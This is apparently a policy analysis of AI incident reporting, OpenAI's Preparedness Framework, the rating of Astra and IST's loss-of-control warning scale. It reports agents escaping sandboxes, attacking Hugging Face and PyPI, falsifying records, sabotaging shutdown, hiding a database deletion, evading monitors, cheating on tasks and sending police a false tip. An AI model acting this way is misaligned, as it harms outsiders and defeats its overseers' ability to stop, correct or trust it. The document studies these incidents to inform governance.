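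Philadelphia police looked for the tip only because Anthropic told them about it on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from*), 81 days after the event. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to another news report cited by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. Discovering the tip therefore took at least 62 of the 81 days, and telling the police took at most 19.

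The police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also objected to hearing nothing for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip About*).

Anthropic took more than five times as long to notice one web form submission as OpenAI took to notice 700 agents attacking another company. This was partly because a spam filter caught the submission, which spared detectives a false lead but also meant that nobody in Philadelphia had reason to complain. Before the summer, Anthropic also generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Small incidents are easy to miss under those conditions, so any count of them is probably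 too low.

### Turning off the internet

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures work, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

This goes beyond routine testing and reporting, but it is near the bottom of Gruetzemacher's ladder. No customer loses a service. The main drawback is missing data, because web research is hard to simulate realistically offline, and other companies run the same tests on the live internet. If the alarm proves false, Anthropic can turn access back on and run the tests it missed, so a company needs little evidence to justify a step like this.

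Anthropic had already taken similar steps after the summer's more serious incidents. It paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It resumed the evaluations after adding a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the training resumed too, but some high-risk environments stayed off until staff could review them. Tying the restart to specific safeguards makes a pause less likely to end just because people are impatient.

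The October suspension of live internet access in evaluations does not cover Anthropic's internal work, where Claude also submitted forms and got around data restrictions. Whoever runs a test also needs to check that it is actually disconnected. In four earlier incidents, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The suspension could also have come sooner. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test in which it was deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. That was probably reason enough to suspend, given how little is lost by suspending.

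### When minor incidents share a cause

The title of Cawley's (2026) news report, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the reason for taking small incidents seriously. Anthropic has some experimental evidence for this. Researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where models had cheated, or could have cheated, to earn rewards. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It had not gone that far before the extra training. A habit of cheating on small tasks can therefore lead to much worse behaviour, although the researchers concentrated the flawed training far more than a developer normally would.

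Minor workarounds also preceded major ones outside the laboratory. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports that AI agents were using a web security service to get around internet restrictions by 6 March 2026. In May and June, agents tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The researchers link at least some of this activity to OpenAI's agents. Someone who had recognised the pattern in March would have had four months' notice of the Hugging Face attack. But this case was chosen with hindsight, and nobody knows how many similar workarounds were never followed by anything serious.

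Many minor incidents should count as one serious warning sign if they show the same tendency across different tasks or models, and if there is evidence that the tendency can cause severe harm when the opportunity arises. The October cases meet both conditions. Several models found ways around obstacles in ordinary work, and the same tendency had already led to real break-ins. Incident-reporting laws also have to settle when related incidents count as one.

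The most worrying break-in occurred during a hacking exercise that was supposed to be simulated. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Link-shortening incidents would never add up to that much damage, but they can still reveal the inclination that led to the break-in.

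Harm can also accumulate without a common cause. One false tip wastes very little police time, but 10,000 could make a tip line useless, even if none of them revealed anything new about the model.

### How much cheating rates vary

Judging whether a pattern is getting worse requires measuring how common it is. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New Gray* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage and deleted a file another team was still using. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA,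 2026) gives the figures for the Claude models and the two worst performers.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan classifies the test as loss of control, though the cheating would count as deviations on Apollo Research's scale. An average also doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, as would one that cheated 4 per cent of the time in all 25.

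Cheating rates from different studies are hard to compare. On one set of hacking tasks, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful attempts, compared with 3.4 per cent in an earlier audit. NIST had found it in 0.3 per cent of all logs for those tasks, but cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not a definitive measure of any model. Instructions also affect the rate. In Kouremetis's study, the sternest warning against cheating cut it from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to make detection more reliable by planting known opportunities to cheat, so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one.

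### Counts, rates and the worst event

The number of incidents is the rate multiplied by the number of runs. At a rate of 1 per cent,

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

so a million runs produce 10,000 incidents, and ten million produce 100,000. A trigger based on a count will eventually fire as use grows, even if the models never change. The 1 per cent is only for illustration. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate below 0.01 per cent of the model's responses for getting around restrictions. That would mean fewer than 100 cases in a million responses, but a fixed count would still only delay the problem.

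The alternatives are to set a trigger on the rate, a change in the rate or the worst single event. Suppose a model makes a million runs a month and cheats in 1 per cent of them. The table shows how four possible triggers would respond to different developments.

| Development | More than 15,000 incidents a month | Rate above 5% | Rate doubles on the same test | Any confirmed break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
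| Use grows tenfold and the model stays the same | Fires | No | No | No |
| A new version cheats in 2% of runs | Fires | No | Fires | No |
| A different model, with 10,000 runs a month, has always cheated in 60% | No | Fires | No | No |
| One run breaks into a company's network | No | No | No | Fires |

No single trigger catches everything, and different triggers justify different responses. A confirmed break-in is a reason to halt the model's access to outside systems at once. If the incident rate doubles, the developer should hold back the new version and look for the cause. A steadily high rate is a reason to keep a model away from work where cheating could hurt someone. Counts make a poor emergency trigger and are most useful to the people who deal with the results, such as tip line staff.

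A trigger based on the rate needs enough runs to be reliable. The UK institute found nine cases in 43 runs, or 21 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The rate also doesn't measure severity. According to The Decoder, the institute has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant.

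Tracking changes in the rate of cheating avoids some of the problems of measuring the rate itself. If an audit misses half of all cheating both before and after an update, the measured rate will still double when the true rate does. At a 1 per cent rate, 1,000 runs should produce about ten incidents, give or take three, so 20 would stand out. With 100 runs, the expected numbers would be one and two, which are too close to tell apart reliably. The audit also has to be the same before and after the update. Anthropic found more incidents after July largely because it searched more records, and under a careless trigger the better search would have counted as worse behaviour by Claude.

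Severe events can be far too rare to noticeably affect any rate. After finding its fourth serious incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts. A trigger based on the worst event would have fired on any of the four incidents.

However, it would need a carefully chosen threshold. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports from users of AI agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Declaring an emergency for every such report would produce far too many emergencies. Requiring that reports be confirmed and involve harm to an outsider would exclude many of them.

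Judging an event only by its outcome also ignores the role of luck. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran the episode from various points, the model continued the attack in most runs. A sensible trigger would count the incident as a near miss, based on what would probably have happened on another run.

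A trigger based on the worst event also depends on someone finding that event. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a break-in from January 2026, and the company discovered it only in August. During those seven months, the break-in could not have set off such a trigger.

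## OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating and other thresholds set by companies

A trigger based on incidents works only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Company safety frameworks can trigger a response earlier because they use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the developer has promised a set response. In 2026 OpenAI used the top level of its framework for the first time, for a model called Astra, and published enough for outsiders to compare what it had promised with what it did.

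### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks whether AI could cause severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated "High" would make existing dangers considerably worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" would create a danger with no clear precedent, so it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

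A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal". A hardened system is one that its owners have made difficult to attack.

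For a Critical model, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it made the promise. Once it does, development can resume as long as the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

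OpenAI runs tests with pass marks fixed beforehand, but the scores don't settle the rating automatically. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs them alongside other evidence and recommends a response, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the leaders. The definition leaves a lot of room for judgement because it gives no number for "many" and no test for "novel", the same problem RAND's planners had with the word "clearly".

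### From warning to release in 27 days

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It made this public the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's first steps, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements, let the rest continue and delayed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that within days OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work.

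OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a bigger interruption. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. The two-week pause looks most like the promised halt, but OpenAI later linked it to the Hugging Face incident.

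OpenAI issued the formal rating on 1 September. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra broadly but reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for vetted users.

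OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, and whether that broke its promise depends on how one reads the promise. On a strict reading, the duty to halt began only with the formal rating, by which time the safeguards existed. But that reading would let a company avoid any halt by delaying the rating, and OpenAI itself tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule the rating out. Even if the duty began on 7 August, it ended once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI published a list of new controls that same day. If those controls met the Critical standard, OpenAI kept its promise without needing to halt; otherwise, work on Astra continued when it should have stopped. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI never defined what would count as specifying the safeguards.

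In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to serious risks. On 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. It had not yet made the revision that it had expected to make beforehand.

Some readers had expected a much stronger response to a Critical rating. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 revision, summarises that level as "do not train further" and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. In practice, OpenAI tightened security, increased monitoring and released the model within a month.

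That may still have been a reasonable decision if the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They still matter for any capability threshold, because a model that chose to hide its abilities would never trigger it. If a model hides its abilities,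 OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the hiding or to assume the highest plausible score, but somebody has to suspect the hiding first.

### An outside check

OpenAI worked with the security company Irregular to test Astra on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 per cent, while Sol solved 34, or 15 per cent. The improvement is large, but a model rated Critical evidently can't break into everything.

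The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a trial with a much harder target than those in the self-replication tests. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practice attacks. The institute developed its recent ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to the full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

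GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

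Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75 per cent. The lack of defenders is probably the biggest difference from a real attack, though defenders would have had to act quickly. Hugging Face took up to two and a half days to shut out its attackers, roughly ten times as long as Astra's best run.

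The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. The result fits the part of the definition about new strategies against hardened targets, since the models had to find their own way in. It is weaker evidence for the part about many real critical systems, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

The result helps show what someone could do with stolen weights, because a thief could run the model without OpenAI's monitoring and train away its refusals. It does not measure the threat a company faces from customers using the public version with its safeguards on. The theft of a Critical model's weights would therefore be a better signpost for emergency measures than the rating itself. The rating helps a government identify which weights it most needs to worry about.

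The test also shows how little time a threshold may leave to respond. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two models had beaten its hardest simulation by December, a pace that surprised the institute. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. By then GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for 89 days, so the published result could confirm OpenAI's rating of the model but came too late to inform its release.

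### Why the ability to self-replicate no longer holds back a release

OpenAI used to track replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy, which it split up in the 2025 revision. It kept a threshold for AI that improves itself, reasoning that a hard-to-track acceleration in AI research might be impossible to undo. It made "Autonomous replication and adaptation" a research category, which it studies but does not use to hold back a model, saying that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough. Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate as grounds for stricter safeguards, but it no longer holds back a release for it either.

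OpenAI's reason was fairly good in April 2025, when the first large end-to-end test was a month old. It is weaker now that Palisade Research and Guan and colleagues have shown agents breaking into machines and installing working models on them. A better defence is that a model that spreads by hacking would need abilities the cybersecurity category already covers. OpenAI's definition reflects this by counting only the harm a replicating model could do without abilities tracked elsewhere. But this defence doesn't cover a small model that spreads through household devices with no login, because that would take little hacking skill.

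OpenAI says it could respond by making replication a tracked category again, but it does not say what level of evidence would require this.

### Slowing down without an incident

A company can also slow down before a model reaches a set level because its leaders think progress has become too fast. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,000 people signed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes its central request, which was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that a slowdown would be possible later.

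Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the first concrete delay. Anthropic had put off its next leading model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

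Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The delay was meant to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He still rejects a full pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, to stop AI systems from building ever better successors faster than people can follow.

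Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay, so each day of postponement would take about 17 days of waiting. Gould and Bostock (2026) studied waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, studied a cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

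| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
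| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | A runaway acceleration in AI progress | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting-period figures assume that companies apply the rule to every new model, not just one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, and Larsen and Dean belong to the group, so these estimates are not independent of one another. They also measure only time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days.

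Amodei had written that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it bought "even an extra year or two", but these steps would buy much less. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add 84 days in total.

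A company that relies on a general judgement instead of a capability threshold can slow down before any test gives a definite result. The disadvantage is that nobody outside Anthropic could have said in advance that November was the month to slow down, and nobody can say what would make the company do it again.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a more definite proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea as one measure among several but warns that companies could game it. Its example is an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities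 warranted, so it could stay within the limit.

### Who should decide

Developers have the best information about their own models and can act on it fastest. In early August nobody outside OpenAI could rate Astra. The company issued a public warning within a day of reaching its conclusion and began restricting the model at once. A regulator would first have had to learn that the model existed, get access to it and run its own tests. OpenAI also accepted burdens, including monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks.

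One objection to these thresholds is that the company judging the model also wants to sell it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a $30 trillion market, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint. Even a sincere executive under that commercial pressure may still decide that the safeguards are good enough.

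AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version better organised than the previous one, but complained that OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can also rewrite the framework when it likes. The 2025 revision cut the number of danger levels from four to two, dropped persuasion as a category and demoted replication.

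Competition can weaken a threshold even if nobody rewrites it. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The clause lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI has to be, although its conditions are sensible and publishing it is better than following such a rule in secret.

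Amodei wants the government to be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and from training it or using it internally. Lifland agrees, though he expects officials to make contested judgements and foresees "many huge problems". He still considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Amodei also argues that companies should stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own.

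It would make sense to let developers start a pause on their own authority but require an outside body's agreement to end it. The developer's knowledge and speed matter most at the start, when somebody has to notice a result and act on it overnight. By the end, the developer's conflict of interest is at its worst because every further week costs it money. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have restricted Astra on 7 August, but it would have needed consent for the restart on 28 August and the release on 3 September. The outside body would need people who already knew the model. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators inside the company, who are meant to have roughly the same access as an employee. They could fill this role if they answered to the outside body instead of Anthropic.

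## A six-step warning scale for loss of control

The thresholds in OpenAI's framework apply only to its own models, and OpenAI itself judges when a model has reached one. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, proposed a warning scale that outsiders could apply to any company's systems. It grades the risk of loss of control by what AI systems have already done in tests and in real use.

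IST uses "loss of control" in much the same narrow sense as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven Kelly wrote the scale, relying mainly on four closed discussions between April and October 2025 with people from AI companies, research groups, universities and policy organisations. They also interviewed researchers and engineers and drew on two crisis exercises. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) says that the exercises simulated a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI company, and that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

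The levels therefore rest on expert judgement. IST does not describe a trial in which several people rated the same incidents independently to see whether they agreed. Such a trial would have required few resources, and the scale's later use suggests it would have been worthwhile.

### Seven indicators

IST begins with seven indicators, the kinds of behaviour to watch for:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing goals that operators do not share while appearing to behave as intended.
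- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs, whether by misstating facts or leaving them out.
- **Self-preservation:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what operators allow.
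- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that produced good results in training but is wrong in a new situation.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated updates and use.

IST found documented cases, or indications, of all seven. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials so it could continue its task. In another, researchers trained a game-playing system on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and kept going right.

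Some of the categories are broad enough to include ordinary faults. As an example of goal misgeneralisation, IST cites a study that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files. Those flaws are a real problem, but very weak evidence about whether anyone could still stop the system that wrote the code.

The indicators also overlap. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, matched the documented behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview and its earlier versions to five of the seven indicators. They listed attempts by earlier versions to conceal their actions under both deception and self-preservation. The upper levels of the scale depend partly on how many indicators occur together, so one act of concealment can count twice toward the rating.

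### The levels

The table summarises the evidence that IST sets for each level. "Production" means real use as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0: Baseline (white) | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1: Low (green) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: Medium (yellow) | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; behaviour in real use is still sporadic |
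| 3: High (orange) | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or known behaviours becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4: Severe (red) | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems able to operate outside their intended limits while undermining safety mechanisms |
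| 5: Emergency (black) | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system pursuing misaligned goals on its own, with effects that cascade across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

IST calls this a system of five warning levels, but there are six counting Level 0. The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema, one of the systems the scale is modeled on, also has a Level 0 baseline below five higher levels.

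The report does not specify which level the world had reached in February 2026, but it states that all seven indicators had already appeared in production as well as in research. This rules out the bottom two levels, so Level 2 was the lowest level possible when IST published the scale.

### Where control becomes irreversible

IST also draws a line on the scale above which "systems cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". Below it, people can still regain control through established safety mechanisms if they act in time. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Verma places the line between Levels 3 and 4 but describes it more cautiously, saying that people can still correct course at Level 3 and that their ability to do so "may start to break down" at Level 4.

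The two descriptions would justify different responses. If nobody can restore control of a system without destructive measures, officials may have to consider shutting down whole datacentres. If people are only starting to lose control, a quick and fairly mild response might still work, and a destructive one could do needless damage.

Another difficulty is that most of the evidence for Level 4 is unrelated to reversibility. IST describes a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. IST sees deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behaviour. The case therefore combined three Level 4 indicators with concealment and measurable harm, which also belong to Level 4. Yet IST also calls it isolated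 and quickly contained, which would put it below Level 4.

IST also doesn't make clear whether an event must show all of the first four kinds of Level 4 evidence or only one, because it separates them with semicolons and no "and" or "or". If all four are required, the deleted database does not reach Level 4 because such incidents were not widespread, but if one is enough, a single harmful mistake could reach that level.

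### IST's own ratings

On 6 August 2026, IST applied the scale to the July intrusion into Hugging Face, the three break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic had disclosed by then, and the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. It rated them all Level 2 because they had spread from test environments to production systems and all pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

These ratings are lower than the criteria suggest. IST identified two indicators in the July intrusion, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and two in the same system are enough for Level 3. In the UK test case that IST called the most worrying of all, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. IST listed three indicators for this case: unauthorised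 resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three in a single case belong to Level 4, two levels above the rating IST gave.

IST may have required all the Level 4 evidence together, or kept the rating low because the maintainer had prevented any harm. Either choice would be defensible, but wouldn't explain why IST rated the incidents below Level 3. If the people who wrote the scale depart from its wording, a government and an AI company with opposite interests will probably disagree much more about how to apply it.

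*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, puts the models in the July intrusion at the highest level of the company's own scale, which measures autonomy. That is compatible with Level 2 on the six-step scale, because people can still stop a system after it has carried out an entire attack without human help. But an official who heard only "highest level" or "Level 2" would be misled.

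### Rating the July intrusion again

IST rated the intrusion before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports on 26 August, so its rating might be different now. The ratings below were made independently of IST.

Whether the incident goes beyond Level 1 depends on what "production" means. The agents broke into a service that other people were using, which IST sensibly counts as production, so the intrusion reaches at least Level 2. A company could argue that the incident took place entirely within an evaluation, because OpenAI was testing the agents and most of them ran on an unreleased model.

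It also meets all three alternative tests for Level 3:

- **A consistent pattern.** Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems in a similar way. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software to it.
- **Two or more indicators together.** IST had already found two.
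- **Growing sophistication or coordination.** IST notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up. Between May and July, the agents' communication also grew from a note about a missing file to a message board with about 1,200 users.

Most of the evidence for Level 4 is also present. Some agents falsified their records, which could count as deception, and hundreds coordinated to get past restrictions, which fits IST's definition of manipulation. IST had already identified two other indicators, bringing the total to four. The agents tried to conceal their cheating, although mainly from an automated checker that did not exist. They also caused Hugging Face measurable harm by copying private code and data. Only the "widespread" criterion is in serious doubt. The agents also met the separate test for systems that operate outside their limits and undermine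 safety mechanisms.

The intrusion does not reach Level 5. Containment failed, but correction worked, and the harm was limited to a few companies.

Read literally, the scale puts the July intrusion at Level 4, but its reversibility criterion puts it no higher than Level 3. Hugging Face cut off access and replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI stopped the tests. Nobody could take back the copied data, but regaining control of the agents required no destructive measures. Level 3 is the better rating because the measures officials need depend much more on whether people can still stop a system than on how many indicators it has shown.

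### Rating the October website incidents

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October did far less harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

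These incidents go beyond Level 1 because the models acted on live websites. They reach Level 3, not just Level 2, because several Claude models had worked around obstacles in several kinds of task, which makes the incidents a consistent pattern rather than unrelated oddities. The published examples show no clear case of three indicators occurring together or of strategic concealment, and Anthropic judged the harm minimal.

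A determined reader could still argue for Level 4. Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its browsing tool, which arguably means it operated outside its intended limits and undermined a safety mechanism. Calling this "severe" would be absurd, but the wording does not exclude it.

The scale barely separates very different events, whichever reading officials choose. If any one item is enough, the deleted database, the UK test, the July intrusion and the website incidents can all reach Level 4. If an event that people can still control never goes above Level 3, all four are rated Level 3. A rating that gives unwanted visa applications the same level as an attack by 700 agents would be little help to someone deciding whether to alert a minister urgently.

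### Two measures in one number

The trouble comes largely from combining two measures: how bad a particular incident was and how common the behaviour has become. Level 4 includes both "measurable harm", which is about severity, and "widespread production incidents", which is about frequency.

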